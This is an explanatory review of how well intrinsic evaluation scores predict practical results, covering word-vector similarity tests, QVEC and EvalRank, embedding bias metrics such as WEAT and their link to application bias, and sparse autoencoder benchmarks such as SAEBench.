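A year earlier, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, had compared six methods. On 14 intrinsic data sets, the best method overall was CBOW, a word2vec algorithm that predicts a word from its neighbours. It came first on 10 of them, but other methods beat it at judging which nouns are typical subjects or objects of a verb. (People are typical subjects of *eat*, but not typical objects.)

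They also had people judge the vectors. In one experiment, paid raters saw a word with a neighbour from each set of vectors and picked the neighbour closest in meaning. For *skillfully*, the choices were *swiftly*, *expertly*, *cleverly* and *pointedly*. CBOW did best overall, but GloVe did better when the candidates were each word's 50th-nearest neighbours. In another experiment, raters had to find the intruder placed among a word and its two nearest neighbours, such as *put* among *finally*, *eventually* and *immediately*. A method called TSCCA did significantly worse than CBOW in the first experiment but at least as well in the second.

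Different vectors also did best in different downstream tasks. Schnabel and colleagues therefore rejected the assumption that one ranking of word vectors holds for all purposes, and recommended comparing vectors on a specific task. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) responded to the same kind of disagreement in nearly the opposite way in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*. They argued that if the ranking depends on the task, task results are not enough to judge vectors by, and researchers also need a standard intrinsic test of the linguistic information vectors contain.

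There is a mathematical limit to what any such test can predict. If the results in two tasks have a correlation of c with each other, no score can have a correlation above

√((1 + c) / 2)

with both. For two unrelated tasks the limit is 0.71. Chiu and colleagues' tasks agreed closely, so this limit does not explain the failures they found. It matters more when the tasks are varied, and it can matter even when the task stays the same and only the program changes.

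In their 2019 study, Wang and colleagues used six sets of word vectors to classify film reviews from the Internet Movie Database as positive or negative. They tested each set with a recurrent network, which processes a review word by word, and with a convolutional network, which detects short stretches of words.

| Method | Recurrent network | Rank | Convolutional network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
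| CBOW | 86.93% | 1 | 85.88% | 5 |
| SGNS | 85.36% | 2 | 88.78% | 3 |
| ngram2vec | 79.32% | 3 | 89.29% | 1 |
| FastText | 73.97% | 4 | 83.69% | 6 |
| GloVe | 70.41% | 5 | 87.56% | 4 |
| Dict2vec | 62.71% | 6 | 88.94% | 2 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.20, so no intrinsic score could have a rank correlation above 0.63 with both. The networks went through the training reviews only five times, and an accuracy of 62.71% on a yes-or-no question suggests that some had not finished learning. Even so, both columns used the same reviews and vectors, and Dict2vec went from last place to second.

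Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze also attributed contradictory results to the peculiarities of individual tasks, and argued for testing vectors directly for that reason. Results also depend on the amount of labelled data. *How to evaluate word embeddings?* (2017) notes that a program with enough training examples can do without ready-made vectors, and that programs learn faster from some vectors than from others. It therefore recommends measuring results after training on only part of the data.

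Test scores also predicted task performance poorly for vectors that cover several languages. Ammar, Mulcaire and colleagues (2016), in *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings*, evaluated vectors that place English, Italian and Danish words in a shared space. They report 17 sets of vectors, but their breakdown by method adds up to 16, and 12 of those are variants of a single method. Scores on a similarity test with pairs of English and Italian words had a correlation of 0.39 with performance at classifying news articles by topic and 0.01 with performance at parsing. The correlations were lower, at 0.07 and −0.29, for a test of whether each word's nearest neighbour in the other language was its translation.

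Ammar and colleagues also pointed out that intrinsic tests usually skip words that have no vector in the set being tested. In a comparison across 12 languages, one method scored 51.0 on an English similarity list but covered only 23% of it, while another scored 43.0 and covered 71%. On the words that all the methods covered, the second method did better. Downstream tasks avoid this problem because they count every test example, including those with missing words.

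### Scores designed to predict tasks

Tsvetkov and colleagues designed a test called QVEC to predict results in tasks better than similarity scores do. They used SemCor, a collection of texts annotated with word meanings, to give each of 4,199 nouns and verbs a reference vector of 41 numbers. Each number is the share of the word's uses that fall into one broad category, such as animal, food or motion. *Chicken* has 0.33 for animal and 0.67 for food, while *duck* has 0.31 for animal and 0.69 for motion, because it is also a verb.

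QVEC compares these reference vectors with the learned ones, position by position. It takes, say, the tenth number in every word's learned vector, correlates this column of numbers with each of the 41 categories, and keeps the highest correlation. The score is the sum over all positions:

QVEC = Σᵢ maxⱼ r(xᵢ, sⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the column for position i, sⱼ is the column for category j, and r is Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. A position that matches no category barely changes the score. Tsvetkov and colleagues wanted this because they thought useless numbers in a vector do less harm in a task than missing information.

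The sum has two defects. It grows with the number of dimensions, so it can only compare vectors that have the same number. It also changes when all the vectors rotate together, even though rotation preserves every cosine and the orientation of word vectors is generally arbitrary. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) fixed both defects with QVEC-CCA, which uses canonical correlation analysis to find the weighted sum of dimensions and the weighted sum of categories that correlate most strongly. The score is the correlation between these two sums.

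They compared both versions against similarity tests, using 21 sets of vectors from 11 methods. For the two grammatical tasks, tagging and parsing, they replaced the categories of meaning with parts of speech. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each score and the results in each task.

| Intrinsic test | Topic | Metaphor | Sentiment | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
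| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| QVEC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Both versions of QVEC predicted performance in sentiment analysis and metaphor detection much better than the similarity tests did. For sorting texts by topic, MEN was about as good. The paper also calls QVEC-CCA an effective proxy for grammatical tasks, but the evidence for this is weak. Its correlation with part-of-speech tagging was only 0.23 across 21 sets of word vectors, which could easily be chance, even though its reference vectors contained the parts of speech that the tagger had to predict. When the researchers added categories of meaning to the reference vectors, QVEC-CCA's correlation with parsing rose to 0.63, but WordSim-353 still predicted parsing better.

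The table also weakens the case for SimLex-999. The correlation between SimLex-999 and tagging was 0.98 across Chiu and colleagues' nine windows but only 0.20 in this table, where the methods differed in many ways. WordSim-353's correlation with tagging was again negative, but much weaker.

QVEC was also less dependable for vectors that were not 300 numbers long, the length used for the figures above. In the 2015 study, the rank correlation between QVEC and sentiment results was 0.78 at that length, but 0.32 for vectors of 50 numbers and 0.60 for vectors of 1,000. Correlations also varied by task in Ammar and colleagues' multilingual experiment. QVEC-CCA's correlation was 0.90 with topic classification but only 0.27 with parsing, while QVEC's were 0.64 and 0.44.

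Blair, Merhav and Barry (2016), in *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations*, tested word vectors by having a program find the odd one out in a group. They generated the questions automatically from Wikidata, a database that records, for example, that the Chicago Bulls are a basketball team and that a basketball team is a kind of sports team. One group contains *Mordor*, *Rohan*, *Shire* and other fictional countries, and *Donkey Kong* is one of its outliers. The program leaves out each item in turn and averages the cosines between the vectors for the rest. If the vectors are good, this average should be highest when the outlier is left out. The English part, WikiSem500, has 500 groups and 2,816 questions. People who could consult Wikipedia answered 68.9% of a sample correctly, and the program answered 57.7% of the full test correctly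 with the best vectors.

WikiSem500's developers tested whether it predicted task results by running it on the vectors from Schnabel and colleagues' study. Its scores had a correlation above 0.97 with sentiment analysis results, but the correlation with chunking was weak or absent. They had expected the chunking result, because the outliers differ from the other items in meaning, not grammar. The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schnabel and colleagues compared only six methods, and two were far behind the rest on most intrinsic tests. A test could reach a high correlation largely by separating those two from the other four.

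### Did the new tests hold up?

In 2019, Wang and colleagues made the same comparison for QVEC, WikiSem500 and the older tests. They used 16 sets of vectors: the six in the table of film reviews, two ready-made sets, and a version of each of these eight that they had processed further. The tasks were tagging, chunking, named-entity recognition, sentiment analysis and translation from English to French.

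No intrinsic test correlated strongly with any of the three labelling tasks. Analogy scores correlated best with sentiment analysis, and similarity scores correlated more strongly with translation, perhaps because a translation program has to match individual words. Wang and colleagues show the correlations only as colours in a chart, so their strength is hard to judge.

They rated both newer tests as poor. They blamed QVEC's results on the quality of its hand-made reference vectors and thought WikiSem500 contained too many rare words. Their vectors' accuracy on WikiSem500 was only 11% to 15%. GloVe was the most accurate on that test and the least accurate on a smaller odd-one-out test. The earlier correlations came from different vectors and programs, so neither result refutes them, but a developer could not assume those correlations would hold for a new selection of vectors.

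### Counting only close neighbours

In *Just Rank*, Wang, Kuo and Li (2022) looked for the fault in the pairs that similarity tests compare. A similarity score depends partly on ordering pairs that are not very similar, and they thought few programs need this ordering. In their view, it should be enough if words with similar meanings lie close together and all other words lie further away.

Their test, EvalRank, uses the quarter of word pairs with the highest human ratings from each of 13 similarity lists. For a pair such as *money* and *cash*, it sorts about 22,000 words by their closeness to *money* and records the position of *cash*. One score, Hits@3, is the share of pairs whose second word is among the three nearest. Another is the average of the reciprocals of the positions.

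They tested EvalRank on 38 sets of word vectors and ten tasks. The rank correlation between Hits@3 and task results was 0.93 for the sentiment of film reviews and 0.90 for sorting citations in scientific papers by their purpose, but only 0.48 for sorting questions by type and 0.31 for recognising paraphrases. On the same film reviews, the correlation was 0.42 for WordSim-353 and 0.47 for SimLex-999, close to the 0.46 and 0.51 that Tsvetkov and colleagues had found with other vectors.

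Rare Word did best of the older lists, with 0.82 on the film reviews. Three years earlier, the study of 16 sets, which shares two authors with *Just Rank*, had suggested leaving Rare Word out of general evaluations. *Just Rank* included no labelling tasks, and several of its ten tasks concern sentiment, so EvalRank may be no better than other tests at predicting performance on tagging or chunking.

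*Just Rank* also shows how researchers can raise a similarity score without improving the vectors. Several published techniques adjust finished vectors so that they spread more evenly in all directions. One of these raised the WordSim-353 score for about four in five sets of word vectors, but lowered accuracy on the film reviews for about the same share. For sentence vectors, the gains in score came mainly from pairs with low similarity, which matter least in most applications.

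Including adjusted vectors also makes the similarity tests look worse. About half of the 67 sets of sentence vectors in the study had been adjusted this way. Across all 67, one standard sentence-similarity test had a rank correlation of 0.40 with sentiment results. When Wang and colleagues left out the adjusted vectors, the correlation rose to 0.64. EvalRank still did better, at about 0.85, but its advantage was smaller.

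### After static word vectors

In 2018, Bakarov still considered it unclear whether intrinsic or extrinsic evaluation was more adequate. The dispute was about static vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, but language models such as ELMo and BERT were already beginning to replace them. These models compute a word's vector from the whole sentence, so *bow* can have one vector in a sentence about a ship and another in a sentence about arrows. Lists of isolated word pairs are therefore poorly suited to evaluating such models.

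Developers could also train the whole model on a task and compare the results directly. Collections of tasks such as SentEval and GLUE made comparison easier because everyone could report results on the same tasks. Choosing the right word list became less important in practice, although nobody had found a test that worked for every task.

Researchers kept using the similarity test in another form, with pairs of sentences instead of pairs of words. In 2022 it was still usually the only test that studies of sentence vectors had in common, and it could be just as misleading. Wang, Kuo and Li compared six ways of making sentence vectors, four of them based on BERT. The vectors with the highest similarity score (71.8) came fifth on the film reviews, with 80.2% accuracy, while those with the lowest (20.3) came first, with 87.0%.

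## Do bias scores on embeddings predict biased applications?

Bias scores on embeddings predict biased applications only under narrow conditions. The most common score closely tracked bias in one application when both were measured with the same words, but not when the words differed. In a second application, it was a poor predictor of bias even when the words matched. A wrong prediction does more harm here than in the tagging experiments, because a developer who trusts a low bias score may release a program that discriminates.

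### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; final version in *Science*, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). WEAT is modelled on a psychological test in which people label words as fast as they can. People are quicker when asked to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of speed.

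The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as stereotypically male and female jobs, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female words. The association of a target word w is

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

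Here is an example with invented cosines.

| Target word | List | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| mechanic | X | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| librarian | Y | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| nurse | Y | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The mean association is 0.15 for X and −0.15 for Y, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.158, so d = 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.90. The largest possible value of d is 2.

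Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. The effect size was 1.50 for flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, 1.41 for European American and African American names with a similar set of pleasant and unpleasant words, and 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words. A related score for 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States.

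The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strong the associations are. If every association in the table were ten times weaker, d would still be 1.90. Adding 0.30 to all four associations would not change it either, although *nurse* would then lie closer to the male words. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

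### Lowering the score without removing the bias

Researchers also tried to remove bias from word vectors. The 2016 paper known for its biased analogies measured a word's gender bias by its projection on a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors of *he* and *she*:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

It sets the gender component of a word's vector to zero unless the word is gendered by definition, as *mother* is. A later method, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in their last number, which the user can drop. Both methods greatly reduced the measured bias.

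*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that most of the gender information remained in word embeddings after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the gender of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both experiments.

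| Method | Clusters match gender: ordinary vectors | Debiased | Classifier accuracy: ordinary vectors | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the gender component | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

This happens because the gender direction contributes little to the similarity of most word pairs. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction. Those components add only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the cosine, and removing them leaves a cosine of (0.60 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.58. After the removal, *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it remains close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

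Gonen and Goldberg argued that a program for screening job applications could still learn from such words to favour men. They did not test an application, so their result shows that vectors with a low bias score can still be biased, but not how much harm the remaining bias does.

### Testing the score against applications

When Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), they knew of no earlier study that had checked whether debiasing embeddings makes applications fairer. Yet they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

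The researchers trained hundreds of models on vectors from word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. To get a wide range of bias, they both weakened and strengthened stereotypes, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. Both methods change which words are neighbours, so they avoid the fault that Gonen and Goldberg found. The researchers then computed WEAT, trained an application while keeping the vectors unchanged, and measured how much better it worked for one group than for another.

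One application was coreference resolution in English, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased program may link *she* to the nurse. The other was hate speech detection on English and Spanish tweets. For both applications, the researchers made separate comparisons for the two parts of the F-score, precision (the share of the program's answers that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct answers that the program finds).

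The researchers published their results as scatter plots and described the correlations in words. For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with application bias for word2vec vectors, but no significant correlation for fastText vectors. For English hate speech detection, WEAT had no overall correlation with application bias. Gaps in recall had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when the researchers altered the finished vectors, and a moderate negative one when they altered the training text. In Spanish, they found no overall positive correlation for bias against women or against migrants, although they had fewer data points.

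Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also had to rewrite the word lists for their Spanish experiments. In the existing translation of WEAT, nearly all the abstract nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to lie closer together.

They concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. They still considered it a good way to describe bias in human texts, and the correlation of 0.90 with employment statistics supports that use.

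### Matching the words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the score and the application tests had measured different biases. For example, one of the standard WEAT lists compares mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test concerns jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors and took new word lists from the applications' data. The table shows the range of rank correlations across the measures of an application's bias.

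| Application | Words used for WEAT | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | Standard lists | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Coreference, gender | From the application's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | From the application's data | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | From the application's data | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

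For coreference, the mismatch had hidden a strong correlation. But Katô and Miyao had also used the matched words, plus close neighbours, to alter the vectors. They therefore used the same jobs to alter the vectors, calculate the WEAT score and test the program, which is the easiest case for a score to predict. Even when WEAT was zero, the program's F-score was about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences, so they advised against using WEAT as a substitute for the coreference test.

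Matching did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful, whereas the coreference test depends directly on which job goes with which pronoun.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) gives another reason for caution about matched data. Orgad and colleagues had introduced a bias score that correlated strongly with bias in applications when they computed both on the same data set. *Choose Your Lenses* computed the score on a different data set and found that it explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias.

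### Contextual models and noisy scores

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for 19 models that compute a word's vector from its context, including BERT and GPT-2. They checked whether models with larger differences between groups, such as religions, on an intrinsic score also had larger differences between groups in use. Thirteen of the 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment were negative, and only a few were significantly positive. None of the five correlations for stereotypes was significant.

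They then looked for mismatches between the intrinsic and extrinsic tests. One intrinsic score, a version of WEAT for contextual models, used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the extrinsic tests concerned toxic language. When they used toxic and non-toxic words instead, eight of the score's nine correlations with toxicity tests rose and the ninth stayed the same. The largest increase, from 0.21 to 0.91, was for gender bias in generated text, but only 12 models were suitable for that test. Most of the correlations were still not statistically significant.

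The extrinsic tests were noisy too, so testing a model in use does not automatically give a reliable measure of harm. Some of the prompts about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped content, and filtering them changed one correlation from −0.42 to 0.11. In a small experiment with GPT-2, raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, increased the share of sentences classed as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%.

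Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that intrinsic scores for contextual models depend heavily on the sentence the researcher puts a word in. They scored random sets of professions with several supposedly neutral templates. "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" contain the same words, but their scores had a slightly negative correlation.

Such noise can hide a real relationship. The correlation a researcher observes is roughly

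observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

If scores from different templates had a correlation of only 0.25 with one another, even a perfect relationship with a perfectly measured outcome would appear as a correlation of only 0.5. That would explain some of the failures, but a developer would still have only the noisy score to go by.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared the intrinsic scores with gender bias in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with that bias, but they tested several scores on only five models, so one strong correlation could be due to chance. They recommended testing fairness in downstream tasks.

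### Does removed bias stay removed?

Developers often adapt a general language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing bias before fine-tuning makes the fine-tuned model fairer. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia.

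The intrinsic score for occupations compared the probabilities the model gave to *she* and *he* in sentences such as "... is a nurse". Debiasing lowered this score but hardly changed the gap between men and women in the finished program, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used *he* as one whose biography had used *she*. When the model started from random weights, and so had learned no stereotypes beforehand, the pattern of bias across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with the original.

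Without debiasing, the intrinsic scores partly predicted bias in the finished program, with correlations of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms such as *gay* and *Muslim*. Steed and colleagues attributed most of this correlation to stereotypes that occur in both the general training text and the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the share of biographies with *she* was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct predictions for women to those for men. A change in the intrinsic score as large as the one debiasing produced for *nurse* was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio. An intrinsic score can help identify the occupations at risk, even though lowering it does not reduce that risk.

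But the fine-tuning data explained only part of the bias. Balancing the pronouns in the biographies had little effect, and removing identity terms from the Wikipedia comments reduced bias only in models that started from random weights. RoBERTa's general training still mattered, since the fine-tuned model classified the single word *gay* as toxic.

### Bias tests on current language models

People now often use language models by writing prompts, which leaves the weights unchanged, so bias from general training may carry over more than it does with fine-tuning. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports a link between bias from general training and bias under prompting for models including Mistral and Falcon.

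Standard bias tests have fared worse in comparisons with more realistic use. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation bias with the bias of seven models when they wrote bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was the least biased in these tasks no more often than a randomly chosen model would be. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* that widely used bias tests rank the same models differently, so a developer's choice of test can decide which model looks fairest. According to *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), multiple-choice tests miss much of what happens in realistic conversations because they fix the possible answers in advance.

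The most direct recent comparison is *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), which used Chilean surnames, some of them associated with the upper class. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, were given only a surname and had to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of school. Seven gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and the difference for Gemini 3.6 Flash was 62 points. When the models were allowed to decline, four declined to infer status from any surname.

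Abdullah X then had the models score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the name. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, with no consistent advantage for elite names.

Across the eight models, the correlation between how strongly a model associated surnames with status and how much surnames affected its decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the effects on decisions were so small that the association score had little to predict. The results for individual models are more informative, because they show that a model can strongly associate a surname with status and still barely use it in a decision. But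 the candidates came with detailed evidence of merit or need, and a surname might have more influence when a model has less other information.

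## What do the standard scores of sparse autoencoders measure?

The standard scores measure how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a language model's activations and how closely its parts match concepts that a tester can name. They do not directly measure whether the SAE has found the features that the model uses. Like the developers of word vectors, SAE developers therefore choose between designs using scores that are easy to compute but whose connection to usefulness is uncertain. Recent audits found that some of these scores are consistent, but that two of them can fall as an SAE is trained for longer, and that partly random SAEs do well on most of them.

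### How a sparse autoencoder works

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than there are numbers in an activation by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. Each activation would then be the sum of a few feature directions, which an SAE tries to recover.

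The SAE's encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list h, most of which is zeros:

h = ReLU(W<sub>E</sub>x + b<sub>E</sub>)

Each entry of h is a latent. W<sub>E</sub> is a table of learned weights, b<sub>E</sub> is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W<sub>D</sub>h + b<sub>D</sub>

Every latent has a direction of its own, which is one column of W<sub>D</sub>. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

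loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|hᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the values of the latents, and λ sets its weight.

A small made-up SAE shows the trade-off. It has three latents, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder uses the same numbers as weights. For the activation (3, 4), the weighted sums are 3, 4 and 5. With offsets of −4, −4 and −0.2 they become −1, 0 and 4.8, so h is (0, 0, 4.8). The decoder, which has no offset, returns (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52. Using the first two latents instead, with h = (3, 4, 0), would reproduce the activation exactly but raise the loss to 0.70. Because training minimizes the loss, it favors using one latent with a small error over using two latents with no error.

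Real SAEs are far larger. Activations in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many of these studies use, have 2,304 numbers, and an SAE for them may have tens of thousands of latents. L0 is the number of latents active at once. Some newer designs fix L0 instead of relying on the penalty. TopK keeps only the k largest latents, and BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of activations. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested sets of latents, so that, for example, the first 2,048 must rebuild the activation on their own and the rest add detail.

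### Sparsity and fidelity

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Even so, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, note that most work on new SAE designs judges progress by the same two quantities that training optimises, which are sparsity and fidelity. L0 measures sparsity. Fidelity can be the fraction of variance explained, as with natural-language autoencoders, or "loss recovered", which checks whether the language model still works when the reconstruction replaces the original activation:

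loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H<sub>orig</sub> − H₀)

H<sub>orig</sub> is the model's ordinary error at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). H* is its error with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and H₀ is its error with zeros there. Suppose the three errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0. The score is (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0) = 0.95. This is nearly perfect even though the reconstruction raises the model's error by 20%, because zeros raise the error so much that almost any other replacement would score well.

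A good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity does not guarantee useful latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, and so explain nothing. Sparsity can also distort the latents. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for pigs and another for mammals has to activate both on a text about pigs. It can activate just one if it learns "mammals except pigs" instead of "mammals". Because of this distortion, called feature absorption, a latent for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

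### Explanations and probes

Automated interpretability uses language models to estimate whether people could understand the latents. In SAEBench, a suite of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini reads text that activates a latent and writes a short description of it. A judge model then receives the description and 14 new passages, four that activate the latent and ten random ones, and predicts which passages activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about ten times out of 14, so a latent with a useless description can still score around 0.71.

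In k-sparse probing, the tester starts with a concept that has labelled examples, such as whether a text is in French. The tester then finds the k latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a probe on those latents alone. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single latent comes close to representing the concept. SAEBench originally used 35 yes-or-no tasks from five data sets. A later version, sae-probes, has 113 data sets and tunes its probes more carefully.

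### Changing the latents

Other scores measure what happens when the tester alters some latents. RAVEL tests whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone. For example, the tester copies selected latents from the model's activation for *Tokyo* into its activation for *Paris*. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Training determines which latents to copy. The score, called disentanglement, is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

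Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The tester trains it to distinguish professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns gender as well as profession. The tester then finds the latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero (this is called ablation), and measures accuracy on a balanced set:

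SCR = (A<sub>abl</sub> − A<sub>base</sub>) / (A<sub>oracle</sub> − A<sub>base</sub>)

The three accuracies are those of the classifier after ablation, the classifier before ablation, and an "oracle" classifier trained on the profession without the bias. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.74 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a probe for each of several classes, such as five professions. Ablating the latents for *dentist* should lower the accuracy of the dentist probe but not of the others. If it lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the others' by 0.03 on average, the score for that class is 0.17.

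### What SAEBench found

SAEBench has eight metrics: loss recovered, the five scores just described, feature absorption, and unlearning. The unlearning metric tests whether suppressing latents makes a model forget hazardous biology without forgetting other subjects. Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

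At the usual sparsity of 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. But they did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. A developer who looked only at the trade-off would have rejected them. Adding latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but for most designs it worsened absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception and generally improved on SCR as they grew.

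Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others with more than 200 active latents, and their advantage in SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests. They also found no single best level of sparsity, and they chose not to combine the metrics into one score because users want different things from an SAE.

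The result resembles the experiments with context windows, in which the vectors that scored worst on most similarity lists worked best in a tagger. But tagging text can be useful in itself, while most of SAEBench's tasks exist only to score SAEs. SCR, for example, imitates the practical job of removing a bias from a classifier, but the tester already has the labels needed to train an unbiased classifier and trains one as the oracle. SAEBench showed that the traditional scores predict the newer ones poorly, but it could not show that the newer ones are a good guide to practical results. On several of its tasks, simpler methods do better than any SAE.

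### How large a difference has to be

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had helped to build SAEBench, audited six scores: the two versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. He first checked reliability by running every test five times on the same published SAE for Gemma-2-2B. He changed only the random seed, which determines things like the choice of examples, so any difference between the five results is noise.

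The amount of noise determines how far apart two SAEs must be before the difference means anything. If a single run has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2. For 95% confidence the usual multiplier is 1.96, but an estimate of s from only five runs is itself uncertain, which raises it to 2.78. The smallest trustworthy difference is therefore

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

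For automated interpretability, s is 0.004, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.004 = 0.016. Two SAEs that score 0.839 and 0.850 in one run each differ by 0.011, which is too little to rank them.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
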